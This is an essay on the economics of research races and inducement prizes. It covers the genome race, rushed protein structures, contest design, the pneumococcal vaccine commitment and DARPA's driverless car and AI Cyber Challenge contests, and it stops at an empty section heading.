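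Ownership of a gene does not always have this effect. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used differences in how readily patent examiners approve applications. Both methods suggested that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or products. One possible reason for the difference is that patenting a gene makes its sequence public, while Celera's contracts limited what people could do with its data. If so, a funder should worry more about rivals restricting access to their results than about rivals patenting them.

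Williams pointed out that a government could have avoided the loss by paying Celera a lump sum to put its gene sequences in the public domain. The company would still have had a reward for entering the race, and researchers would not have had to wait.

### Was the race worth it?

The main possible benefit was an earlier sequence. Within months of Celera's announcement, the public project brought its completion date forward by two years, and many observers gave Celera the credit. Celera probably sped up the project by less than that, because the project might well have beaten its original 2005 target without a rival. Its leaders had thought in 1996 that sequencing was too slow and too expensive, but it was getting faster and cheaper, and the pilot projects were already under way. The project might also have moved just as fast if governments had offered the extra money unprompted, although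 Celera gave them a reason to do so that they had previously lacked.

The race did not have to save much time to make up for Celera's restrictions. If we count one year for the 1,047 genes that became freely available in 2002 and two years for the other 635, the restrictions add up to about 2,300 gene-years. Williams counted 27,882 human genes, so making the whole genome available one month earlier would also have gained about 2,300 gene-years. This calculation still overstates the harm from the race, because without Celera nobody would have had those genes in 2001.

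This rough calculation treats all genes as equally valuable and leaves out the cost of sequencing the genome twice. If that cost was about $300 million, saving a year would have had to be worth that much to society, which seems plausible because biologists all over the world were waiting to use the sequence. The race was probably worth having, but the case for it depends on the months it saved, since scientists would eventually have had a sequence without Celera.

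### Haste in structural biology

The genome race was a single contest, and the public project had the money and the will to continue after it ended. Structural biology offers better evidence of how racing usually affects the quality of research. Scientists in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most of them grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. They deposit the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure on objective measures, such as the level of detail the data can show.

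Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, began with a model of a scientist deciding when to publish. The longer she works, the better the result, but the more likely a rival is to publish first. Her expected reward is

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πa + (1 − π)b]

Here m is the time she spends, r is the rate at which she discounts later rewards, P is the importance of the project and Q(m) is the quality she reaches. She finishes first with probability π, and then receives a share a of the credit. If she finishes second, she receives a smaller share b.

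Suppose a scientist could publish a result of quality 80 today or spend six more months raising it to 95, and that coming second would halve her credit. Ignoring the discount rate, if there is a 20% chance that a rival will publish in those six months, waiting is worth 95 × 0.9, or 85.5, so she should wait. If the chance is 40%, waiting is worth only 76, and she should publish now. The project's importance multiplies the value of both options, so it affects the choice only by attracting more rivals. The model therefore predicts that scientists will rush their work most on the most important questions.

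To test this, Hill and Stein examined 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein in the archive. They counted a race whenever a second team had deposited a structure of the same or a closely related protein before the first team's structure became public. They also estimated each protein's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure, using only facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

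They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with proteins at the 10th. Those at the 90th were in races about 10% of the time, compared with 6% for those at the 10th. Teams finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, but the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a structure that far below the average is worse than about three-quarters of the rest.

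Differences in difficulty seem to explain only a small part of why structures of important proteins are lower in quality. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each structure, which is a good guide to its difficulty, the effect shrank by only a tenth. They also looked at structural genomics groups, public programmes that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and care less about being first. They did not hurry their important proteins, and the quality of their structures fell less with importance than it did for other groups. In a separate survey experiment, researchers in several fields said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks on a project that seemed very competitive.

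The evidence on quality is stronger than the evidence on speed. The archive records when a team X-rayed its crystal but not when the team started trying to grow one, and growing one can take longer than everything else. The measure of rivalry also misses teams that gave up early, though they too may have made scientists hurry.

Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they nearly always needed a completely new experiment. Each one cost about $120,000, more than it would have cost for the first team to take more time. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on such experiments since 1971.

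Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that came second in these races were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. Scientists rush even though the runner-up gets some credit and anyone can look up a structure's quality scores in the archive, so sharing credit and measuring quality are not enough to stop the rushing. Scientists would have more reason to slow down if journals and funders gave more credit for quality and less for being first.

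### Independent attempts and hurried copies

Celera and the public project used different methods because their leaders disagreed about which would work, and each side had enough money to act on its opinion. Structural biologists had much less to disagree about. They used the same X-ray technique to solve 89% of the structures from the period of Hill and Stein's study. Two teams in a race were also working on the same protein, so the second team's work nearly duplicated the first's.

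A race is most useful while informed people still disagree about the method and some of them can fund the less popular one. Once everyone has settled on the same method, new entrants mostly add speed and duplication. A funder can sometimes tell which situation it is in by asking each team whether it would expect to fail if its rival did. If every team says it probably would, the race provides very little protection against failure.

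The funder may also have to pay for work that the race leaves undone. In 2001 Celera had a draft to sell and no reason to spend two more years closing gaps. If the public project had been another company with the same incentives, both might have stopped at a draft of the human genome.

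## How inducement prizes work and what they require

A prize for a complete human genome would have given Celera a reason to keep sequencing after it had a draft to sell. The sponsor would not have needed to know in advance who could finish the sequence, which is the main advantage of a prize over a grant.

### How a prize sorts the teams

Suppose ten teams want to work on a problem, and each attempt costs $200,000. One team has a 50% chance of solving the problem, and the other nine have a 2% chance each. Each team knows its own chances, but the sponsor sees only ten similar proposals.

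Suppose ten teams could each attempt a problem for $200,000. One able team has a 50% chance of solving it, and the other nine have a 2% chance each. If the sponsor offers a $1 million prize, the able team enters because it can expect to win $500,000. The others stay out because each can expect at most $20,000. The sponsor then pays $500,000 on average for a 50% chance of a solution. Grants to all ten teams would cost $2 million and succeed 58% of the time (1 − 0.5 × 0.98^9), so the nine weaker teams would add eight percentage points for $1.8 million. A single grant to a team picked at random would succeed only 6.8% of the time.

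The sponsor doesn't have to set the prize precisely, because any amount between $400,000 and $10 million would attract the able team and keep out the rest. But a sponsor that already knew which team was able could buy the same 50% chance with a $200,000 grant. The $1 million prize costs a sponsor without that knowledge $300,000 more on average.

This sorting works only if teams judge their own chances correctly. A weak team that thinks it has a 30% chance of winning will enter. The sponsor loses nothing from this mistake, but the team will almost certainly waste the $200,000.

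If the able team cannot raise its $200,000, nobody enters, and the sponsor keeps its money but its problem is still unsolved. Borrowing may not help, because lenders have the same trouble picking the good team that led the sponsor to choose a prize. A lender who cannot tell the ten teams apart would put the chance of success at 6.8% and want $2.9 million back if the team won, nearly three times the prize. A lender who knew the able team's chances would want only $400,000 back if it won, which the prize would easily cover.

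A team with some money of its own can solve this problem. If it puts in $50,000 and asks to borrow $150,000, the lender can infer that it is the able team, because a weak team would risk $50,000 for an expected gain of less than $20,000.

### Patents, prizes and contracts

Governments can also reward inventors with patents or hire them under contract. Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) was the first formal account of how the choice between prizes, patents and contracts depends on what researchers know that the government does not. Williams's *Innovation inducement prizes* summarises two of Wright's results.

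If the government and the inventor both know a project's costs and benefits, a prize or a contract is better than a patent, provided the patent does more economic damage than the taxes that would fund the prize or contract. For example, suppose a pill costs $10 to make, 100 patients would pay $60 for it and another 100 would pay $30. A company with a patent earns the most by charging $60, which brings in a profit of $5,000. The other 100 patients go without a pill worth $20 more to each of them than it costs to make, a total loss of $2,000. The government could instead pay the inventor a $5,000 prize and let anyone make the pill. The inventor would do just as well, and all 200 patients would get it. Taxes also do some economic damage, but a small tax on everyone usually does less than a large mark-up on one product.

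Wright also found that patents have the advantage when only the researchers know what an invention would be worth and the government has to fix its terms in advance. A government that cannot tell a useful pill from a useless one may promise a $5,000 prize for a pill nobody wants, and a company that knows better has no reason to point this out. A patent on a useless pill earns nothing, so under a patent system the company would drop the project.

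A prize works better when the sponsor knows what a result is worth but not who can produce it or at what cost. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, give military equipment as the natural example, since the buyer decides for itself what a weapon is worth. A contract is better if the sponsor can also find out, by negotiating with firms, which would do the work most efficiently. It can then make an offer to those firms alone. But negotiation takes time and may be politically impossible.

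Sometimes no single party knows enough to tell whether a product is worth developing. One firm might be able to develop it cheaply but think the market is small, while another has evidence of a large market but would find the work too expensive. The first firm should go ahead, but it doesn't have the second firm's evidence. Gallini and Scotchmer point out that patents, prizes and simple auctions all fail to combine the two firms' information.

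The size of the prize also affects how hard a team tries, which the ten-team example left out. For example, a result might be worth $10 million to society, with only one firm able to attempt it. Spending $1 million gives the firm a 30% chance of success, $2 million gives 45% and $3 million gives 52%. With a $10 million prize, the second million adds $1.5 million to the firm's expected reward and the third adds $0.7 million, so the firm spends $2 million, which is also best for society. With a $5 million prize, the second million adds only $0.75 million, so the firm spends $1 million. A sponsor that offers the smallest prize anyone will compete for may therefore get less effort than the result justifies.

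### How many rivals to admit

In contest theory, the branch of economics that studies competitions for a reward, a tournament is a contest in which the best entry by a fixed date wins.

Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, modelled a research tournament and found that the sponsor should limit entry, because each researcher tries less hard as the number of contestants grows. This loss of effort is a separate problem from the excess entry that a race can attract.

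In a common textbook contest, a team's chance of winning equals its share of everything the teams spend. If n equal teams compete for $1 million, each spends

$1 million × (n − 1) / n²

Two teams spend $250,000 each, three spend about $222,000 each, and ten spend $90,000 each. Total spending rises from $500,000 with two teams to $900,000 with ten, but the sponsor will use only the best entry. If an entry needs $200,000 of work to be any good, the sponsor should admit no more than three teams.

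The case for a small field is weaker when success depends on an unusual idea rather than hard work, because each extra team adds another chance that someone will have the idea. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments*, which covers 755 software contests, found that most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better.

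A sponsor that limits entry has to choose whom to admit, which brings back the problem the prize was meant to avoid. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, proposed selling the places. In the ten-team example, the able team would pay up to $300,000 for a place and a weak team would pay nothing. But an auction makes the shortage of money worse, because an able team without cash also has to find an entry fee.

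### When to tell teams about their rivals' results

A sponsor also has to decide whether to announce a success at once or wait until the contest ends. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies this choice for problems that may turn out to be impossible.

In a numerical example of their simplest case, two teams compete for $1 million over two rounds, and each round costs a team $90,000. The problem has a 50% chance of being solvable. If it is, each team has a 50% chance of finding the solution in each round.

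Suppose results are announced, the first team to solve the problem wins the whole prize, and both teams fail in the first round. The chance that the problem has a solution falls to 20%, so a team that tries again has a 10% chance of success. If it succeeds, it will receive $750,000 on average, because the other team might succeed in the same round and split the prize. The expected payoff of a second attempt is therefore $75,000, which is less than the attempt costs, so both teams give up.

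Suppose the sponsor instead keeps results secret until the end and divides the prize equally among all who succeed. A team that has failed knows only about its own failure, so it still puts the chance that the problem has a solution at one in three. Success would bring it $625,000 on average. The second round is therefore worth about $104,000 to the team, so it continues, which raises the chance that at least one team succeeds from 37.5% to 47%.

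The table shows what a second round is worth to a team that has failed once and has not heard of a rival's success.

| | Results announced | Results secret |
|---|---|---|
| First solver takes the whole prize | $75,000 | $62,500 |
| All solvers share the prize | $75,000 | $104,000 |

Secrecy alone makes things worse, because a team fears that its rival has already won. Sharing the prize without secrecy doesn't help either, because each team still learns that the other has failed.

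Halac and colleagues found that the usual arrangement, a public contest in which the winner takes all, is best if everyone knows the problem has a solution, or if the teams' methods are so different that one team learns nothing from another's failure. Secrecy can waste effort, since a team may keep working after its rival has solved the problem.

### The conditions for a prize

A sponsor has to specify its goal without specifying the method. *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* (Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot, 2011) concludes that prizes suit a buyer who knows what it needs but not which technology would provide it. The usual failure is a badly chosen target. In 1992 a group of American electricity companies offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator, and Whirlpool won the following year on the technical specifications. But most of the money depended on selling at least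 250,000 units by 1997, and too few people bought the refrigerator, which many blamed on its price. According to Williams, Whirlpool never received the prize. The sales requirement kept the sponsors from paying for a poorly chosen technical target.

The test also has to be reliable, and cheap enough to apply to every serious entry. Otherwise it can attract teams that the prize should keep out. Suppose that in the ten-team example the judges pass one worthless entry in ten, and a weak team can produce a plausible entry for $50,000. If the judges draw lots among the entries that pass, all nine weak teams will find it worth entering. The $1 million then goes to a worthless entry 50% of the time and to a real solution only 33% of the time. The losers would also have good reason to dispute the result. Even with honest entries, judging can be difficult. Gallini and Scotchmer warned that the sponsor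 of a vaccine prize might pay for the first acceptable vaccine just before a better one appeared.

A prize makes most sense when the sponsor doesn't know who could solve the problem. If only three laboratories are capable and everyone knows them, contracts would probably be cheaper and would avoid the secrecy that a contest encourages. That secrecy can outlast the contest, since a winner who only has to demonstrate a solution doesn't have to explain how it works.

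The teams most likely to succeed have to be able to afford to enter. If they can't, the sponsor may never find out, because teams that stay away leave no record. Low turnout could mean that the problem is too hard, the prize is too small, or nobody could pay for the work in advance.

Teams also need to believe that the sponsor will pay. The able team in the example would enter for $1 million if it thought the sponsor was at least 40% likely to reward a solution. For a $450,000 prize, it would need to be 89% sure, so a sponsor with a poor reputation has to offer more. The sponsor could win trust more cheaply by putting the money in an independent account and appointing outside judges. A tournament removes much of the problem because the sponsor has to pay somebody however good or bad the entries are, but it may then pay for a poor result.

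### Paying in stages and sharing the cost

Milestone awards pay teams for reaching intermediate goals, as NASA did when it replaced Kistler's contract. They help teams that are short of money. For example, a $200,000 attempt might be split into a $50,000 prototype and a $150,000 final stage. An able team might have an 80% chance of building a working prototype and then a 62.5% chance of finishing, or 50% overall. A weak team's chances might be 10% and 20%, or 2% overall.

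If the sponsor pays $150,000 for a working prototype and $850,000 for a solution, the able team needs only $50,000 of its own, because the first award pays for the second stage. A weak team can expect about $17,000 from entering and still stays out. The sponsor's average payment rises from $500,000 to $545,000, since it sometimes pays for a prototype that does not lead to a solution. The extra $45,000 seems a small amount to pay for letting in a team that would otherwise have stayed away, but the arrangement depends on a second reliable test. If weak teams could build the prototype as easily as the able one, the award would attract all of them.

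A sponsor can also combine a grant with a prize. It might cover $150,000 of the costs of any team that spends $50,000 of its own money, and offer $500,000 for a solution. Only the able team enters, and the sponsor pays $400,000 on average. The sponsor would have to check that teams spend the grant on the work, because otherwise a weak team could enter and keep the money.

Gallini and Scotchmer describe a more exact version for several firms that differ in efficiency. The sponsor offers a menu of fixed fees and prizes, and each firm's choice reveals how efficient it is. Brennan and colleagues similarly conclude that the sponsor should bear more of the cost in advance when the research is less likely to succeed. Che, Iossa and Rey, in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, combine a cash prize with the contract for implementing the idea. In their model, the sponsor should favour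 the inventor for that contract only if the idea is valuable enough.

### Getting the result into use

Disclosure and licensing rules cover results that the winner might otherwise keep private. Of the 21 contests whose terms Brennan and colleagues list, four required winners to transfer their intellectual property, 14 required them to license it and three required neither. A licence lets the sponsor use an invention but may not help other researchers. A sponsor that wants the winner to publish everything will usually need to offer a larger prize to make up for the winner's lost sales.

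Williams also mentions buying a patent and releasing it. The usual example is poor evidence for this approach. It is the French government's supposed purchase, in 1839, of the patent on the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph. *Inventing Prizes*, a historical study of innovation awards, points out that Daguerre never had a French patent and got his reward by lobbying. Many technical improvements followed, and free access may still have encouraged them.

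An advance market commitment is a promise to subsidise purchases of a product that does not yet exist or is not yet available in large enough quantities. In Williams's illustration, donors add $15 to the $1 a poor country pays for each treatment with a new vaccine, up to a fixed number of treatments. In return, the manufacturer agrees to keep the price low afterwards. Because the subsidy depends on countries choosing to buy, donors don't pay for a vaccine that meets the specifications but nobody wants.

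The commitment is also meant to solve what economists call the hold-up problem. Once a company has built a vaccine factory, buyers can bargain the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose, which leaves the company to bear the cost of the factory. A company that expects this will build too small a factory, or none. Donors can prevent this problem by fixing the terms before the company invests.

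### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that companies competed for ten-year contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose, and that each received a share of the fund in proportion to the annual supply it promised. GSK and Pfizer each initially promised 30 million of the 200 million doses needed each year, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

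Tying the money to supply was important because, with a simple subsidy on each dose, a single company with a small factory would eventually have collected the whole fund. A larger factory would only have let it collect the money sooner.

By 2018 nearly half the children in the eligible countries were receiving a pneumococcal vaccine. Kremer and colleagues report that the programme had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. How much of this the commitment caused is disputed. One pneumococcal vaccine was already in use in rich countries when the donors made the commitment, and versions for the strains common in poor countries were in late trials. The programme is therefore weak evidence that such a commitment can lead to an invention.

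The advance commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccine may still have led companies to build larger factories. Kremer and colleagues, who had helped to design the programme, concede that nobody knows what would have happened without it. Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which the international agency GAVI also bought over a similar period, but without an advance commitment. In the eligible countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine.

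This is reasonable evidence that the commitment helped, but it compares only two vaccines, which may have spread at different speeds for other reasons. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of signed reviews of the paper, suggests further checks on its estimates. Kremer and colleagues also argue that the vaccine does so much good for its price that even a small chance of speeding it up would have justified the programme. That is a good argument for the commitment over doing nothing, but not over ordinary purchase contracts or grants to build factories.

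Critics also complained that $3.50 a dose was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that the relevant comparison is with the lowest price at which companies would take part, because the harm from lives lost if the deal failed would have far outweighed any money the donors saved by offering less. On their assumptions, even a 4% risk of companies refusing $2 a dose would have made $3.50 the better offer. They accept that at least one company would probably have taken less than $3.50, since both later continued to supply the vaccine at $2.90.

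A vaccine that is still far from trials would need a different design from the pneumococcal programme, which kept some money back for later suppliers. That encouraged competition and helped bring in a cheaper Indian vaccine in 2019, but doing the same for a vaccine not yet invented would reduce the reward for being first. Kremer and colleagues think such distant targets might bring larger benefits, but they expect politicians to prefer closer ones. Companies with a nearly finished product lobby harder, and politicians get little credit for benefits that arrive after they leave office.

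## The DARPA Grand Challenge

DARPA, the American defence research agency, offered prizes for a vehicle that could drive itself over rough country at a useful speed, which nobody had yet built. The pneumococcal commitment, by contrast, paid for more of a vaccine that companies had nearly finished developing. Congress wanted a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, but only a few research groups were working on the problem, and their prototypes often moved very slowly. DARPA held three contests, in 2004, 2005 and 2007, partly to attract people who would not normally work on a defence project.

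### Two races across the desert

The first contest offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in less than ten hours. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), 106 teams applied and 15 qualified, but two of those withdrew before the start. The best of the remaining 13, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle called Sandstorm, covered 7.4 miles before it went off a mountain road and got stuck on an embankment. A rock the size of a football stopped another vehicle. A third flipped over at its first sharp turn, and the giant truck TerraMax kept backing away from bushes.

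DARPA kept its $1 million. The teams had paid for their own vehicles, since the rules barred them from using federal money. DARPA announced a second contest the next day and later doubled the prize.

This time 195 teams applied, 160 of them new. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that 23 vehicles started the 132-mile course on 8 October 2005, that five finished, and that all but one went further than Sandstorm had the year before.

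| Vehicle | Team | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley | Stanford University | 19.1 mph |
| Sandstorm | Red Team (Carnegie Mellon) | 18.6 mph |
| Highlander | Red Team Too (Carnegie Mellon) | 18.2 mph |
| Kat-5 | Gray Team | 17.5 mph |
| TerraMax | Oshkosh Truck | 10.2 mph |

Stanley won the $2 million with a time of 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes faster than Sandstorm. TerraMax finished the next day, outside the ten-hour limit.

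DARPA had also become better at choosing which vehicles would race. In 2004 it chose most of its shortlist from technical papers. In 2005 it asked for videos, sent staff to test 118 vehicles on a standard 200-metre course, and then ran 43 of them in eight days of trials at a speedway. Scores at each stage correlated with results in the desert, which DARPA took as proof that its selection worked. That conclusion is reasonable, although nobody knows how the rejected vehicles would have done. Better selection cannot explain the whole improvement, because Sandstorm raced in both years and went from 7.4 miles in 2004 to 132 in 2005.

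The rules also reduced the secrecy that prizes tend to encourage. Every team had to submit a technical paper, and DARPA published the papers, so teams in the second contest could study the vehicles from the first.

### What changed between 2004 and 2005

DARPA had told competitors that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically cover the course. The Stanford team concluded that it needed better software rather than a more exotic vehicle, and fitted sensors and computers to a Volkswagen Touareg. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a list of 2,935 points that marked out a corridor between 3 and 30 metres wide, with speed limits. The software therefore did not have to plan a route, but it had to find safe ground within the corridor, which was the difficult part.

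*Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) explains how the car's software detected obstacles. Five lasers on the roof scanned the ground ahead, and the computers combined the readings into a map of small squares. In the simplest version, they marked a square as blocked if two nearby points differed in height by more than 15 cm.

The two readings often came from different moments, so the computers needed an exact measurement of the car's tilt at each. An error of half a degree would make a point 30 metres ahead seem about 26 cm too high or too low, and a flat road could look like a wall. On test data, the simple method marked 12.6% of drivable ground as blocked. Instruments precise enough to prevent these errors would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, more than the team could afford.

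The team found that the error grew with the time between the two readings. It therefore treated the measured height difference as partly random, with a variance proportional to that time, and used probability to decide whether there was an obstacle. For example, a 20 cm difference probably means a rock if the readings are a hundredth of a second apart, but may only mean that the car has pitched forward if they are half a second apart.

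To tune the method, a person drove Stanley over clear ground. The software labelled the strip the car had crossed as drivable and a strip on either side as blocked. It then adjusted one setting at a time and kept the changes that improved its accuracy. False obstacles fell from 12.6% of drivable ground to 0.002%. The share of the side strips marked as blocked barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.0%, so the software had not removed the false obstacles by calling everything drivable. That share was low because most of the ground in the side strips was flat.

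Stanley's lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was far enough to drive at 25 miles an hour. The team thought the car would need to reach 35, and at that speed it would cover 22 metres in 1.4 seconds. A camera has a longer range, but the look of a desert road changes with the light, the dust and the surface. The software therefore learned the colours of the patch that the lasers had just found to be clear, then looked for the same colours up to 70 metres ahead. It could adapt from pavement to grass in less than a second. The software used the camera only to control the car's speed, because a change of colour does not always mean an obstacle. If it found no clear corridor for the next 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 miles an hour.

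These methods help explain how Stanley finished, but they may not explain why it won. Four vehicles with other software also finished, and 11 minutes is a small margin in a race of nearly seven hours.

### City streets in 2007

In the desert contest, officials paused the slower vehicle when another caught up with it, so the software never had to handle moving traffic, one of the main difficulties of driving. For the third contest, the Urban Challenge, DARPA (2006) announced a 60-mile course through a mock town, with a six-hour limit. The vehicles had to obey traffic laws while merging, navigating busy junctions and avoiding obstacles.

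DARPA held the final on 3 November 2007 at a former air force base in California, with 30 cars driven by professionals as traffic. Of the 89 teams that applied, 35 reached the trials and 11 reached the final. By mid-morning, officials had removed almost half of the finalists. They stopped TerraMax moments before it drove into a building. Six vehicles finished, including those from Cornell and MIT, which had collided with each other at low speed.

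Stanford's Junior crossed the line first, a minute ahead of Carnegie Mellon's Boss. But the judges also counted traffic offences. MIT Technology Review's *champion robot car declared* (2007) reports that they gave the win to Boss after checking the cars' data, score sheets and video. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that there were 150 officials, each with a copy of California's driver handbook. Boss won $2 million, Junior $1 million and Virginia Tech's Odin $500,000.

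PAVE's *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked*, a post by Princeton's team, reports that Congress had declined to renew DARPA's power to pay prizes, so the winners would receive trophies instead of money. According to The Register's *Feds pony up $3.5m for robot race* (2006), a defence official restored the cash that December. Dozens of teams without grants had already applied by their October deadline, when the reward was a trophy. In total, fewer than half as many teams applied as in 2005, when 195 did, but the problem was also harder, so it is unclear how much the lack of prize money mattered.

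DARPA also gave 11 teams development grants of up to $1 million each, in return for limited rights to use the technology. The grants could have totaled $11 million, about three times the prize money. Five of the six finishers had received one, all except Little Ben, from a team led by the University of Pennsylvania. The grants probably helped, but DARPA had chosen the teams for the strength of their proposals, and many of them might have finished without the money.

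### Who paid for the contests

The 2005 contest cost DARPA about $7.8 million on top of the $2 million prize, so the prize was only about a fifth of its spending. Deciding the winner was easy and objective because DARPA's electronics timed every vehicle. Most of the cost came from running the race safely. DARPA had to survey the route, track vehicles over 500 square miles of desert and have a crew follow each one in a truck, ready to stop it by radio. The $7.8 million came to about $340,000 for each vehicle that started, which is cheap only compared with a military development programme.

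Nobody seems to have added up what the teams spent. The 43 semi-finalist teams in 2005 had more than 1,000 members, many of whom worked in their own time. If each gave the equivalent of three months' work at $80,000 a year, their labour would have been worth $20 million, ten times the prize. Sponsors also provided cars, computers and cash. Make's *Cars Without Drivers* (2008) found that teams in the 2007 contest ranged from large groups with millions of dollars to five or six tinkerers who had modified their own cars. The better-funded cars generally drove better.

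DARPA therefore got far more work than it paid for, and other engineers could use what the losing teams had learned.

### Did the contests create the self-driving industry?

The best evidence that they did is the participants' later careers. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. Michael Montemerlo, Dmitri Dolgov and Anthony Levandowski also worked on the project. All three were Thrun's co-authors on *The Stanford Entry in the Urban Challenge* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008), which described Junior. Dolgov later became co-chief executive of Waymo, the company that grew out of the Google project. Another co-author, Jesse Levinson, co-founded the robotaxi company Zoox.

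Carnegie Mellon's team had a similar influence. Chris Urmson, the first author of the team's paper, *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, led Google's project for several years and then co-founded Aurora with Drew Bagnell, another of its authors. A third, Bryan Salesky, co-founded Argo AI. The contests also produced an important sensor. Team DAD, which finished twelfth in 2005, had built a rotating unit with 64 lasers. Its founders sold a version through their company, Velodyne, and most of the finishers in 2007 used it.

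But many of these people were already roboticists, and although the rules kept federal money out of the vehicles in 2005, public grants had paid for much of the research the teams drew on. DARPA had funded an autonomous land vehicle in the 1980s. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon car steered itself for about 98% of a drive across the United States, with people working the brakes and accelerator, and a German car drove itself most of the way from Munich to Denmark and back. Thrun and colleagues acknowledged a long history of research on finding roads, and compared their method of labeling terrain from human driving to earlier work by Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon.

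The contests therefore probably sped up the industry's development rather than creating the industry. They gave a scattered field a common problem and showed companies which teams could build a working car. Nobody knows how much difference this made, because computers and sensors were also improving and Google might have hired many of the same people without a race. Looking back after ten years, DARPA (2014) conceded that the effects were not easy to quantify.

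### The long gap before commercial service

Six cars had driven through traffic without help by the end of 2007, but Waymo did not open a paid taxi service until December 2018, in Phoenix. Most of its cars there still carried a human safety driver, and the company opened driverless rides to the general public only in 2020. Other companies spent billions of dollars and gave up. Argo AI closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024.

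One reason for the delay is that finishing a race is weak evidence of safety. A car that averages one crash every 20 miles still has a 5% chance (e^(−3)) of driving 60 miles without one, so a clean run in the Urban Challenge could not confidently rule out even that crash rate. Communications of the ACM put American road deaths at about 40,000 a year. Americans drove roughly 3 trillion miles a year at the time, or about 75 million miles for each death. No contest of a few hours could show that a car was as safe as a human driver. The Urban Challenge also had no pedestrians, and its cars drove at no more than about 30 miles an hour.

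In 2026 driverless taxis are a real business, but only in certain cities. R&D World describes autonomous vehicles on streets from Austin and San Francisco to Shanghai, and says they might one day replace private cars. The military goal of making one-third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 proved even harder to reach, and the armed forces missed it. DARPA had warned in 2006 that vehicles still could not operate safely in all environments, as they would need to when working closely with soldiers.

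### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to the format with the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built automated systems to find and repair security flaws in widely used open-source software. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, so they knew many of the right answers.

A system could prove it had found a flaw by producing an input that triggered the flaw. It earned more points for a patch that stopped the input from triggering the flaw and kept the program's normal functions intact. Faster answers scored higher, and inaccurate submissions lowered a team's score. Computers could do most of this checking, so it cost much less than following robots across a desert.

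Seven systems competed in the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Team Atlanta, led by researchers from Georgia Tech, won $4 million. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori won $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA had already paid $1 million to each of seven small companies to help them compete, and $2 million to each of the seven teams that reached the final. More than two-thirds of the $29.5 million in awards therefore did not depend on the result of the final.

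The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. These are better evidence of the systems' practical value, because planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. But nobody knows how many natural flaws the programs contain, so the contest could not measure what share the systems missed.

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software, and four did so when the results came out. It offered another $1.4 million to teams that helped put the technology to use in critical infrastructure. The released systems were not easy to use, because the teams had designed them for the contest's large cloud-computing budgets. Trail of Bits produced a separate version of its system, Buttercup, that could run on a laptop.

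Automated repairs also create work for open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. A patch can pass every test and still remove a feature that users need, or hide a fault without correcting it. Someone who knows the program has to check for these problems before accepting the patch, and the contest's automatic scoring did not account for that work.

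## What economic studies of prizes have measured

To measure a prize's effect, economists have to estimate what would have happened without it. For DARPA's driverless car contests, which began in 2004, they would have to estimate when driverless cars would have arrived otherwise. Such estimates are difficult because sponsors often choose fields where they already expect progress, so a field that does well after a prize might have done well anyway. Inventors may also have left other useful work to compete, which would reduce the prize's net benefit.

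A prize can look effective when it only moves inventors from one field to another. Suppose two similar fields each produce 50 patents a year, and a prize in the first attracts five inventors who would each have produced a patent in the second. The fields now produce 55 and 45. An economist who compares them will find a gap of 10 patents, although the total is still 100.

Few studies deal with either difficulty. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that reviewed the evidence for a large funder, found only one study that tried to establish whether inducement prizes cause more innovation. Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that runs prizes, still saw a gap in the evidence. Sponsors tailor each prize to its problem, so few prizes are similar enough to compare. Challenge Works also pointed out that many of the same difficulties affect studies of other ways to support innovation.

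### A century of farm machinery

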